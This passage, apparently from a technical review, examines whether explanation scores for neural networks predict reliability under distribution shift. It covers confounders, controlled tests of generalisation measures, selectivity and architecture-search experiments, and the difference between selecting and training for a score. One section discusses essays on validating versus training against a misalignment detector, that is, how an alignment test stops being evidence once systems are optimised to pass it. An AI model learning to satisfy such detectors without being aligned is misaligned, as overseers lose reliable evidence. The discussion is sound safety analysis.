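| Bensmail | Logistic regressions and random forests with varied settings | Clusters of SHAP explanations | Similar accuracy across clusters |
| Thackshanaramana | Trees, linear models and neural networks | Agreement between SHAP rankings | Not tested directly; the stablest family was the least accurate |
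| Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues | Ordinary and 1-Lipschitz image networks | MeGe and ReCo | Scores differed at similar accuracy |
| Colin and colleagues | Six vision transformers | People's understanding of features | None found |
| Jia and colleagues | Seven image networks | Annotation overlap | Positive, but on birds it depended on one network |
| Majdandzic and colleagues | 327 small DNA networks | Clarity of attribution maps | None found overall |

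Only Liu and Udell deliberately varied accuracy, and they did so by changing the amount of data, which can affect stability directly. A better study would train many networks on the same data, apply the same explanation method to all of them, and measure their accuracy on one large test set. It would report the relation between explanation scores and accuracy separately for networks trained with the same recipe, for different recipes with one architecture, and for different architectures. Repeating the experiment with less data would show how much of any relation comes from sample size.

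The researchers would also have to report each score relative to its chance level, so that a high score due to a dataset with few features or a test with an easy wrong option is not mistaken for success. They should include both weak and strong networks, because Fel and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet suggests that the relation between explanation scores and accuracy may change as networks improve.

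Such a study would need far more than six or seven models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers need about 85 independent measurements. For entropy or input stability, that means 85 networks. Retraining stability gives only one measurement per recipe, so with ten networks per recipe, the study would need 850 networks. That is feasible for small networks like the 390 trained in the DNA experiment, but it would be very expensive for foundation models.

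## Whether a score adds information once accuracy is known

Accurate networks tend to do better under distribution shift. If networks with better explanation scores also stayed more accurate under shift, the scores might only reflect their original accuracy, and could then be useless for choosing between networks whose accuracy is already known.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the influence of a third. For an explanation score S, reliability under shift R and validation accuracy A, it is

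partial correlation = [r(S,R) − r(S,A) × r(A,R)] / √([1 − r(S,A)²] × [1 − r(A,R)²])

where r(S,R) is the ordinary correlation between S and R, and so on. The product r(S,A) × r(A,R) is the correlation that the score and reliability would have if accuracy were the only link between them.

Suppose accuracy correlates 0.8 with reliability, and the score correlates 0.7 with accuracy. If the score's correlation with reliability is 0.56, the product of those two figures, then its partial correlation with reliability, controlling for accuracy, is zero and the score adds nothing. If the score's correlation with reliability is 0.70 instead, the partial correlation is (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.43, or about 0.33.

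The table adds a third score, which is unrelated to accuracy. In every row, accuracy alone explains 64% of the variation in reliability.

| Score's correlation with accuracy | Score's correlation with reliability | Partial correlation | Variation explained by accuracy and score together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 68% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 73% |

The third score would look the weakest in a study of raw correlations, but it adds the most because it doesn't overlap with accuracy.

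The formula can mislead when validation accuracy is a noisy measurement. If the validation set is so small that noise lowers both of accuracy's correlations by a tenth, to 0.72 and 0.63, the useless score in the first row has a partial correlation of 0.20. It seems to add information because it helps estimate accuracy on familiar data, which a larger validation set would also do. The formula also captures only linear relationships, so it could undervalue salience entropy, whose best values in face detection were in the middle of the range.

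### Confounders

A confounder affects both the score and reliability, so it makes them rise together even if neither gives further information about the other. Four confounders are likely in experiments with explanation scores.

- **Architecture.** One design may have steadier maps than another and also cope better with blurred images, for unrelated reasons.
- **Training time.** Many scores improve over the course of training, and so does accuracy.
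- **Regularisation.** Training on noisy inputs can smooth a network's gradients, which makes its maps cleaner, and can also make its predictions more robust to noise.
- **Task difficulty.** Photographs of single objects on plain backgrounds tend to produce accurate networks and concentrated maps. A study that pools easy and hard datasets will find that the two go together, but a team chooses among networks for one task.

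Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove these confounders. Imagine ten DenseNets and ten ResNets, all with a validation accuracy of 95%. The DenseNets have a stability of about 0.8 and an accuracy of about 70% at a new hospital, while the ResNets have a stability of about 0.5 and an accuracy of about 60% there. Within each group, stability and accuracy at the new hospital are unrelated. Across all 20 networks, they are strongly correlated, even after controlling for validation accuracy. But the study has compared only two architectures, and there is a 50% chance that the more stable one would also be more accurate at the new hospital by coincidence. The score also can't help a team choose among DenseNets.

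Researchers therefore need to compare networks that have the same architecture, training and task. The experiment with bracket strings included a similar check of whether attention heads predicted more than the training settings did.

### When only accurate networks remain

Teams usually discard weak networks before comparing the rest, and researchers often do the same, as in the DNA experiment that kept only networks with an AUROC of at least 0.97. This filtering narrows the spread in accuracy, which changes the correlations between the scores and reliability. Assuming linear relations, halving the spread lowers the correlation for the useless score in the table from 0.56 to 0.24, and cutting the spread to a fifth lowers it to 0.05. For the score that started at 0.70, the correlation falls to 0.49 and 0.36 respectively. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the ordinary correlation approaches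 the partial correlation.

The correlation between a score and reliability across a broad mix of networks can greatly overstate how much the score will help in choosing from a shortlist of good ones. A score that correlates only weakly with reliability among good networks may still be related to it across all networks.

Filtering networks by accuracy can also reveal a relation between a score and reliability. Suppose a network can get right answers from a shortcut or from genuine evidence, and how much it uses one is unrelated to how much it uses the other. A score that measured only shortcut use would then be unrelated to the use of genuine evidence. But among networks with the same high accuracy, one that uses the shortcut less must get more of its right answers from genuine evidence, so the score would predict which network will do better when the shortcut stops working. This is the strongest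 theoretical reason to expect explanation scores to be useful among equally accurate networks, and a study that doesn't control for accuracy could miss the relation completely.

### Controlled tests of generalisation measures

Researchers who study generalisation have already faced these problems. They look for complexity measures, numbers computed from a trained network and its training data, that predict the network's generalisation gap. This gap is the difference between the network's error on new data and on the training data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, and their methods would suit explanation scores well.

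They varied seven hyperparameters, the settings a team fixes before training: batch size, dropout (how often training switches off random units), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimisation algorithm. Three values for each gave 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000.

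Training stopped for each network when its loss on the training data reached the same low value, because otherwise the loss would have predicted the gap. The tiny differences in loss that remained still had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap.

The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. They calculated it across all the networks, then within small groups of networks that differed from each other in only one hyperparameter. They averaged the group results for each hyperparameter, then took the average of those seven values.

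To show why the second calculation matters, they considered a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. Its correlation across all the networks is 0.362, so it orders about 68% of pairs correctly, because two networks picked at random usually differ in depth. But in the controlled test, depth is constant for six of the seven hyperparameters, so the correlation falls to 0.11, or about 56% of pairs ordered correctly.

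The table shows some of the real measures. A positive number means that networks with higher values had larger gaps, as the theory behind the measures predicts.

| Measure | All networks | Controlled average | Only depth differs | Only dropout differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Inverse margin (high if the correct class wins narrowly) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
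| Spectral bound (how much the layers can stretch an input) | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| Sharpness (high if small changes to the weights cause errors) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| The true gap plus random error | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The spectral bound comes from a mathematical guarantee about generalisation, yet networks with higher values generalised better. The inverse margin ranks networks well when they differ in depth, but usually ranks them in the wrong order when they differ in dropout. Neither result is apparent from its average of 0.12. Sharpness is the most successful of these measures.

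The last row shows how well a nearly perfect predictor would do. This predictor ranks the networks by their true gap plus random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. It reaches only 0.49 in the controlled test, because matched networks often have nearly equal gaps. An explanation score could therefore be informative even if its correlation within matched groups is modest.

Jiang and colleagues also used mutual information to test how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. They calculated the percentage reduction for someone who already knows one or two of the hyperparameters, and took the lowest result for each measure. The spectral bound removes 8% of the uncertainty for someone who knows the depth, compared with 20% to 28% for someone who knows any other single hyperparameter instead. Much of the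 bound's predictive power therefore came from reflecting depth, which a team can look up.

### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that averaging over groups is still too lenient, because a measure can do well on average and fail completely in some groups. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, and varied the learning rate, width, depth, dataset and number of training examples.

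They used pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two layers or three. For each pair, they trained ten networks with each setting, compared every network in one group with every network in the other, and recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap. They left out comparisons where the gaps differed by no more than measurement noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 tests of width.

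Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was always wrong. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them had trouble predicting the effect of depth. One of the better measures did well when the depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

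Judging a measure by a single failure among so many tests is a severe standard, and the researchers treat it as the start of the analysis. They also report how each measure does in 90% of the settings, and look for the conditions in which it is dependable. A team that compares only four-layer networks can ignore how a measure performs on five-layer ones, but it needs to know that the measure works on networks like its own, which an average over every architecture will not show.

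Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict generalisation without influencing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. The size of its learned weights can indicate how well it will generalise, because data that are easy to separate lead to small weights. But doubling all the weights after training doesn't change the classifier's answers. Similarly, an explanation score could be a useful sign among networks trained the usual way but lose its meaning when the training changes.

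### The same test for explanation scores

A complexity measure is meant to predict a network's performance on familiar data without a validation set. A team using explanation scores to choose among networks already has validation accuracy and wants to know how the networks will perform on unfamiliar data. To test explanation scores with the method used for complexity measures, researchers would replace the generalisation gap with accuracy under shift and also hold validation accuracy constant.

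The 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier would be almost ideal for this, because they differed only in random seed and had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated photographs varied much more. Researchers could compute each network's salience entropy on ordinary photographs and check whether it predicted accuracy on the pixelated ones. With 50 networks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.39.

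Two experiments in earlier sections come close to comparing models matched on accuracy. A simulated user given LIME's explanations often picked the better of two random forests with nearly equal validation accuracy. This is evidence that the explanations added information, although the simulated user knew which features were artificial. In the other experiment, explanation scores did not distinguish two small handwritten-digit networks that had nearly equal accuracy on clean images but performed very differently on noisy ones.

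### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a score that they recommend for choosing among models of similar accuracy. Their Explanation Reliability Index rests on four axioms, or requirements for a reliable explanation:

1. It should change little when the input changes slightly.
2. It should treat duplicate information consistently. If a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, merging the two should not change the explanation.
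3. It should change little between successive versions of a model, if the model itself has changed little.
4. The average explanation should change little when the data shift slightly.

The index has a separate version for each requirement and another for data that form a sequence over time. Each has the same form:

index = 1 / (1 + average distance between the original and the new explanation)

If a small change to an image lowers the face cell of a four-cell map from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises one background cell from 0.1 to 0.2, the straight-line distance between the two maps is 0.14, so the index is 0.88. An explanation that never changes has an index of 1.

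Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the index's main weakness is that an uninformative explanation can get a perfect score. They tested a method that gives the same explanation for every input. It scored 1.00 for stability over time, but a simple model built from the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in the outcome. A method that multiplies each input by its gradient scored only 0.21, but the features it ranked highest explained 87% of the variation. The researchers therefore say that teams should combine the index with a test of usefulness.

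The fourth requirement concerns average explanations, though it sounds closest to reliability under distribution shift. If half of a network's maps moved from the face to the background after a shift and the rest moved the other way, the average could stay the same and the index would be 1. Even if no map changed, the predictions could be wrong.

Most of the experiments compare explanation methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, on the same trained models. The results can help a team decide how to explain a network it already has, but not which network to choose, because the explanation method doesn't change the predictions.

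The published figures are also hard to use because some index scores seem to be mislabeled as distances. One table lists a distance of 0.9968 for integrated gradients under small changes to EEG inputs, which would make the index about 0.50, but the appendix lists the index as about 0.997.

### Choosing a checkpoint by the index

Sengupta and colleagues ran one test of model selection, using simulated data on electricity demand. When training was stable, the index chose the same checkpoint as the usual rule of taking the lowest validation loss. The predictions were therefore identical, and explained 91.2% of the variation in demand (R² = 0.912). The researchers call this a sanity check. It shows that the index need not lead to a worse choice, but in this test the index added nothing to validation loss.

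They expect the index to be more useful when training is noisy and several checkpoints have similar losses, but their main text gives performance figures only for stable training. An appendix on a forecasting network lists the choices for ten random seeds. The two rules agreed for seven seeds according to its text, but for only six according to its table. For the other four, the index chose a checkpoint whose validation loss was within 1% to 2% of the lowest. The table doesn't give the accuracy of either choice on new data, so it is unclear whether accepting the slightly higher loss brought any benefit.

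Training time is a serious confounder here. The version of the index for successive checkpoints measures how much the explanations change from one to the next. The researchers prove that, under a smoothness condition, it is at least

1 / (1 + L × average change in the weights)

where L is a constant that depends on how sensitive the explanations are to the weights. A network whose weights have stopped changing therefore scores 1, however poor its predictions are. In the forecasting experiment, the explanations became more stable as training went on, but the checkpoints with the lowest loss all came from the first 15 epochs. Choosing by stability alone could favour networks that had trained for too long. To test the index properly, researchers would have to compare checkpoints from the same stage of different training runs.

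### Errors on single cases

An explanation score can also help identify which of a single model's predictions are likely to be wrong. Vahedi, Abayomi-Alli and colleagues studied this in *A Governance-Oriented Evaluation of Explainable AI in Business Analytics*, using a public dataset on credit-card customers. Their model, which was XGBoost rather than a neural network, predicted which customers would default with an AUC of about 0.78.

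Entropy measured how widely each explanation spread importance over the features. False negatives, the customers whom the model wrongly expected to pay, had much more dispersed explanations, with an odds ratio of about 6.58. For example, if 20% of the comparison cases had dispersed explanations (odds of 1 to 4), that ratio would mean about 62% of the false negatives did.

A bank could use the dispersion of a model's explanations to decide which applications a person should review. But for individual applications, dispersion has to add information to the model's predicted probability rather than to its validation accuracy. Explanations may be more dispersed when the evidence is mixed, and the predicted probability may already reflect that uncertainty. Dispersion adds information only if it separates right predictions from wrong ones among customers with the same predicted probability, and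 the odds ratio alone doesn't establish that.

A link between dispersion and errors within one model also does not show that the model with less dispersed explanations is better. The table gives an invented example.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with dispersed maps | 20% | 50% |
| Error rate on those cases | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate on the other cases | 10% | 2% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 6% |

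In both networks, errors are more likely when the map is dispersed. But network B has far more dispersed maps and fewer than half as many errors, so a team that chose the network with more concentrated maps would choose the one that makes more errors.

The credit study also shows that stability can be of little help in choosing between retrained models. When Vahedi and colleagues retrained their model, the new versions made the same decision in about 99.5% of cases, and their overall feature rankings had a correlation of about 0.99. This consistency is reassuring, but it leaves almost no difference between the versions for a score to measure.

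### Confidence and agreement as rivals

An explanation score should also add information that easier-to-compute predictors of accuracy under shift don't provide. Two of these predictors need examples from the new conditions but no labels, so a hospital with a new scanner could use them as soon as it had some images.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a network's accuracy on new images from its confidence in each answer. Suppose a network gets 90% of the validation images right. The team finds the confidence level that 90% of all the validation images exceed, say 0.7, and then counts how many of the new images exceed it. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Each network has its own threshold, so a network that is generally overconfident doesn't automatically get a higher estimate.

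The other predictor is agreement between networks. If two networks give the same answer for 80% of the new images, at least one of them is wrong on each of the remaining 20%, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. To rank several networks, a team can measure how often each agrees with the others, although this favours networks that resemble the majority, as choosing the network with the most typical map would.

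Confidence and agreement between networks can both fail as checks when the networks rely on the same shortcut. The network that relied on the corner box in the images of crosses might have been fully confident in its wrong answers, and others like it would have agreed with all of them. An explanation could add the most in cases like this, because the network's attribution maps did reveal the box. However, a sound network's maps highlighted the box too.

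Comparisons of internal evidence with confidence have had mixed results for language models. Counterfactual simulation beat confidence in the price task, but signs of uncertainty did at least as well as internal evidence in the arithmetic study and better in the olympiad trial. All three tests concerned individual answers, so they do not show which is better for choosing between networks.

In a fair test between networks, researchers would compute every predictor on the same unlabelled images from the new conditions. They would first predict each network's accuracy there from its validation accuracy, confidence and agreement with the other networks, and then check whether adding the explanation score improved the prediction for networks not used to fit it. The improvement would have to justify the extra computation needed to produce an attribution map for each image, since confidence already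 comes with every prediction.

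## What happens when networks are trained or chosen for the score

A score could pass that test on ordinary networks and still become a worse guide to reliability once a team starts favouring networks that score well, much as a spelling test is a worse guide to how much a child reads if the child has memorised the word list. The team can favour high scores by training several networks as usual and keeping the best scorer, or by adding the score to the training loss so that each weight update tends to raise it.

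### Changing a map without changing a prediction

The simplest reason for doubt is that a network's attribution maps can change while all its predictions stay the same. The final layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With C classes, the probability of class 1 is

p₁ = exp(f₁) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_C)]

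where f₁ is the logit for class 1, and so on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a second network that adds the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit. Since exp(f₁ + g) = exp(g) × exp(f₁), the factor exp(g) appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The two networks therefore give the same probabilities for every possible input. But the gradient of the class 1 logit changes from ∇f₁ to ∇f₁ + ∇g, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the input, and g can be any smooth function.

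Suppose a face detector receives only two pixels, x from the face and y from the background. Its logit for "real" is 2x and its logit for "fake" is 0. The gradient of the "real" logit is 2 for the face pixel and 0 for the background pixel, so the salience map puts all the importance on the face. A second detector has a "real" logit of 2x + 10y and a "fake" logit of 10y. The difference between the logits is still 2x, so its predictions are identical, but the gradients of its "real" logit are 2 and 10. The map now puts five sixths of the importance on the background pixel, which does not affect the predictions. The normalised salience entropy rises from 0 to 0.65, and the annotation overlap falls from 1 to 0.

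A shared term can also make a bad network look good. If a detector relied only on the background, adding a suitable function g of the face pixel to both logits would move the highlight to the face. The usual training loss doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on the probabilities, which g leaves unchanged. In principle, a network trained to produce good maps from one logit could therefore learn such a g without changing its predictions.

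The problem affects maps made from a single logit, a common choice for gradient saliency, and can also affect Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. It does not affect maps made from the probabilities, the loss or the difference between two logits, because the shared term g cancels in all of them. Adding g therefore cannot reduce GradMask's penalty, which uses the difference between two logits.

Probabilities and the loss also have drawbacks. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a small, rapid ripple can spoil the gradient of the loss, as in the earlier one-number example. This gradient is also close to zero when a network is very confident, so noise from training can dominate the map. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods in the Grad-CAM family tend to work better with probabilities, while those that resemble integrated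 gradients work better with logits. A team comparing networks should at least use the same kind of output for all of them.

### Better maps from less accurate networks

Ordinary networks often have sensible gradient maps, which is puzzling because logit gradients could be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical, and these may differ from what distinguishes the class from others.

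They tested this idea by training a ResNet-18 in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These included score-matching, which pushes the logits to fit the distribution of real images, anti-score-matching, which does the opposite, and gradient-norm regularisation, which penalises large gradients. They checked whether the logits had captured what each class looks like by altering random inputs to raise one class's logit, then measuring how often a separate network recognised that class.

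| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The researchers then replaced the pixels that each map marked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. If a map is good, the network should stay accurate without those pixels. The maps from score-matching and gradient-norm regularisation did best, and those from anti-score-matching did worst.

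This could have happened because some networks cope better with missing pixels, so the researchers also tested the ordinary network with each of the four sets of maps, using the maps to choose which pixels to remove. The maps from score-matching and gradient-norm regularisation explained the ordinary network better than its own maps did.

A team choosing by this test would have rejected the most accurate of the four networks. The anti-score-matching network had worse maps and lower accuracy than the ordinary one, so the experiment does not show that improving maps always lowers accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret also found score-matching settings that gave better accuracy than the 72.20% in the table. But the results show that training can improve maps without improving predictions, as some mask-based methods did for chest X-rays.

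### Training networks to have selective units

Researchers have also trained networks directly for a property that makes their parts easier to describe. A unit is a single element of a network's layer, and in an image network it responds to one visual pattern wherever the pattern appears. Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit responds to one class compared with the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

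selectivity = (highest class average − average for other classes) / (highest class average + average for other classes)

A unit that responds to only one class, such as horses, has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0. If a unit's average response is 0.9 to horses and 0.1 to everything else, its selectivity is 0.8. A network full of "horse units" and "car units" can seem both understandable and well trained.

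Morcos and colleagues disabled units one at a time and found that selective units were not especially important. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from disabling it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers.

Disabling single units gives weak evidence, however, because other units may compensate. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later study that disabled many units together and found that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Disabling units also cannot show whether a network needed selective units to begin with, because the rest of the network adapted to them during training.

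Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing the training loss to

classification loss − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
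|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5.0 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Making the units less selective raised accuracy by two percentage points, and cutting selectivity to a third of its usual level did not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value of α tested.

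Two other networks gave similar results, except that lower selectivity did not improve their accuracy. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two points. A VGG16 network could lose four fifths of its selectivity with a drop in accuracy of half a point.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had only moved from single units into combinations of units, which the penalty does not measure. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last layers. Rewarding selectivity stopped many units in the ResNet-20 from activating at all. Changing the activation function fixed this, but rewarding selectivity still reduced accuracy sharply.

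These experiments used ordinary test images, but Leavitt and Morcos examined distribution shift in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020). Networks with less selective units did better on naturally corrupted images, while networks with more selective units were harder to fool with inputs designed to mislead them. The same change in the score can therefore make a network more reliable under one shift and less reliable under another.

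The results are strong evidence against training networks for class selectivity, but they do not show whether selectivity is informative in networks trained without that goal. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first few epochs, so it may be a sign that training is going well even if the finished network does not need it. However, the 20 ordinary ResNet-18s had almost the same average selectivity, so it would have been little help in choosing among them.

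### Searching for interpretable architectures

A team can also search for network designs that score well. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, built a system called XNAS that looks for architectures with both high accuracy and high "introspectability". This score measures how differently a network responds to different classes. For each image, it joins the activations from all the layers into one list. It averages these lists over the images in each class, then computes

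introspectability = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of classes

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations have the same proportions and 0 when no unit is active in both. For example, if two units have average activations of 3 and 1 for cats and 1 and 3 for dogs, the cosine similarity is 0.6, and this pair of classes contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the average. With ten classes, there are 45 pairs to average.

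The search covers 15,625 designs with six connections, each of which can take one of five forms, such as a convolution or pooling (which averages neighbouring values). XNAS starts with 64 random designs, trains them and measures both qualities. It favours designs that no other design beats on both, then combines and alters them to produce the next generation. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results after 34 generations.

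| Search | Highest accuracy | Median accuracy | Highest introspectability | Median introspectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 87.7% | 84.3% | 0.328 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy and introspectability | 87.9% | 74.6% | 0.552 | 0.196 |
| Both, plus training for introspectability | 87.7% | 74.2% | 0.654 | 0.249 |

When Carmichael and colleagues added introspectability to their architecture search, the highest accuracy was almost unchanged. Across the networks, however, they found a clear trade-off between accuracy and introspectability, which was greater on harder tasks. More accurate designs had more convolutions, while more introspectable ones had more pooling. Some highly introspectable networks predicted no better than guessing.

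The researchers note that this trade-off seems to contradict Cynthia Rudin's argument that people don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But Rudin compared different kinds of model, while XNAS compares designs of the same kind.

More introspectable networks had some practical advantages. Carmichael and colleagues estimated confidence by comparing an image's activations with the average activations for each class. In networks with introspectability above 0.18, this estimate predicted accuracy better than the softmax probabilities. The comparison also helped them find mislabelled images. These results suggest that introspectable networks are easier to debug, which fits the separate-property view.

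The researchers also report that more introspectable networks had lower "generalisation error". They seem to mean a smaller generalisation gap, not better predictions, since the more accurate networks had higher "generalisation error". They report no test under distribution shift, so the search does not show whether introspectable networks are more reliable on unfamiliar images.

People can also deliberately alter a network's explanations while keeping its accuracy, as *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates.

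### Picking the best of many

Even without training for a score or tampering with it, a team that picks the top scorer from a large group should expect its reliability to be less impressive than its score. Suppose a team has 100 networks whose scores and reliability both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the highest of n normally distributed values should be above the average, in standard deviations:

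expected maximum = [0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942]⁴

Among 100 networks, the highest score is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If score and reliability are jointly normal, a network's expected reliability, in standard deviations from the average, is its score in the same units times the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer's expected reliability is therefore 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 standard deviations above average.

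| Networks to choose from | Expected score of the top scorer | Expected reliability of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

The top scorer among 100 networks still has about a one in five chance of being less reliable than average. The practical gain may also be small. If a score correlated at 0.3 with accuracy on pixelated photographs across the 50 ResNet-50 copies, choosing the top scorer would raise the expected accuracy from 19.7% to about 21.3%.

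Under these assumptions, selecting by score is still worthwhile, because expected reliability keeps rising with the number of candidates. Selection can reduce reliability if the relation between score and reliability changes at high scores, as it did for salience entropy in face detection.

Selection can also backfire if a few networks score well for the wrong reason, and the risk grows with the number of networks compared. Suppose one network in 100 relies on a shortcut that gives it high validation accuracy and the tidiest maps. A team choosing among three networks has a 3% chance of picking such a network. The chance rises to 10% with ten networks and 63% with 100.

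### Why selection is gentler than training

A high score is less likely to result from flaws in the score itself when it is used to choose among a few ordinary networks than when networks are trained to raise it. Ordinary networks are not rewarded for scoring well as they learn. Training for the score adjusts the weights thousands of times, and each adjustment can raise the score in whatever way is easiest, including through its flaws.

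*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* makes this argument about tests of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. It compares two ways of finding a French speaker. If someone asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular phrase in French, people who do not speak French will look up the translation, so knowing the phrase will no longer be evidence of speaking French.

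Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and measured how well each network kept its accuracy on the training data as they disabled more units. Training did not reward this robustness, and it had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

The researchers then repeatedly took 48 of the combinations at random and chose the one with the most robust networks. They picked one of the five most accurate combinations 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. On average, the chosen model's test accuracy was one percentage point below the best available.

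A score that measures how well a network works with some of its units disabled can be misleading if the network was trained to work that way. Dropout does this by switching off some units during training. Morcos and colleagues used it on networks that were memorising random labels, which can't generalise. These networks barely lost accuracy on the training data until the share of disabled units exceeded the share that dropout had switched off, and the same was true of networks trained on correct labels. A score based on disabling no more units than dropout did would therefore not have distinguished the two kinds of network.

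This is good evidence that an internal score can remain useful when networks are selected for it but fail when they are trained for it. But the selection experiment measured accuracy on familiar data, where a validation set would also have worked, and it included many combinations of settings that probably differed widely in accuracy. The experiment does not show that the score could separate equally accurate networks or predict which would do best under distribution shift.

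Gentle selection also cannot make up for a weak score or a lack of good candidates. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers the objection that only 1% of systems might be aligned, and that these might be only twice as likely as the others to pass the test. About 2% of the systems that passed would then be aligned.

Selection and training are not always clearly distinct. XNAS only selects networks, but it builds each generation from those it selected in the last, so the selection pressure accumulates. Pressure also accumulates when a team keeps changing its training recipe until the maps look right. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on misalignment detectors, points out that an ordinary training loss already contains many indirect signs of alignment. It argues that some signs are more useful in training and others are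 better left out, because what developers leave out of training affects what they can measure afterwards.

Explanation scores involve the same choice. A team that trains with CYBORG may get better predictions, but it can no longer treat a close match with human annotations as independent evidence that the network uses the right features.

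## Choosing a network without being misled by its explanations

A team can keep explanation scores out of training and still use them to compare the finished networks, as long as it considers more direct evidence of reliability first. Suppose a hospital has three networks that detect a lung disease in X-rays. It has measured their accuracy on 2,000 of its own validation images and on 500 labelled images from a second hospital, where it plans to use the network it chooses. It has also calculated the normalised salience entropy of each network's 7 by 7 Grad-CAM maps.

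| Network | Validation accuracy | Accuracy at the second hospital | Salience entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.2% | 78% | 0.62 |
| B | 90.8% | 84% | 0.80 |
| C | 86.0% | 71% | 0.45 |

The team would choose network A by validation accuracy, B by accuracy at the second hospital, and C by lowest entropy. C has the tidiest maps but the worst predictions. Even if the team used entropy only to decide between A and B, it would pick A, which is six points less accurate than B at the second hospital.

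Suppose C relies on a marker that the first hospital's portable scanner prints in the corner of each image. Staff use that scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the marker predicts the disease fairly well. The marker is small, so C's maps are as concentrated as a map spread evenly over about 6 of the 49 cells. B relies on the texture of both lungs, which the disease changes, and its maps are as spread out as an even map over about 22 cells. A relies partly on the marker and partly on the texture. No image from the second hospital has the marker, so C classifies every patient there as healthy, and its accuracy is 71% only because 71% of those patients are healthy.

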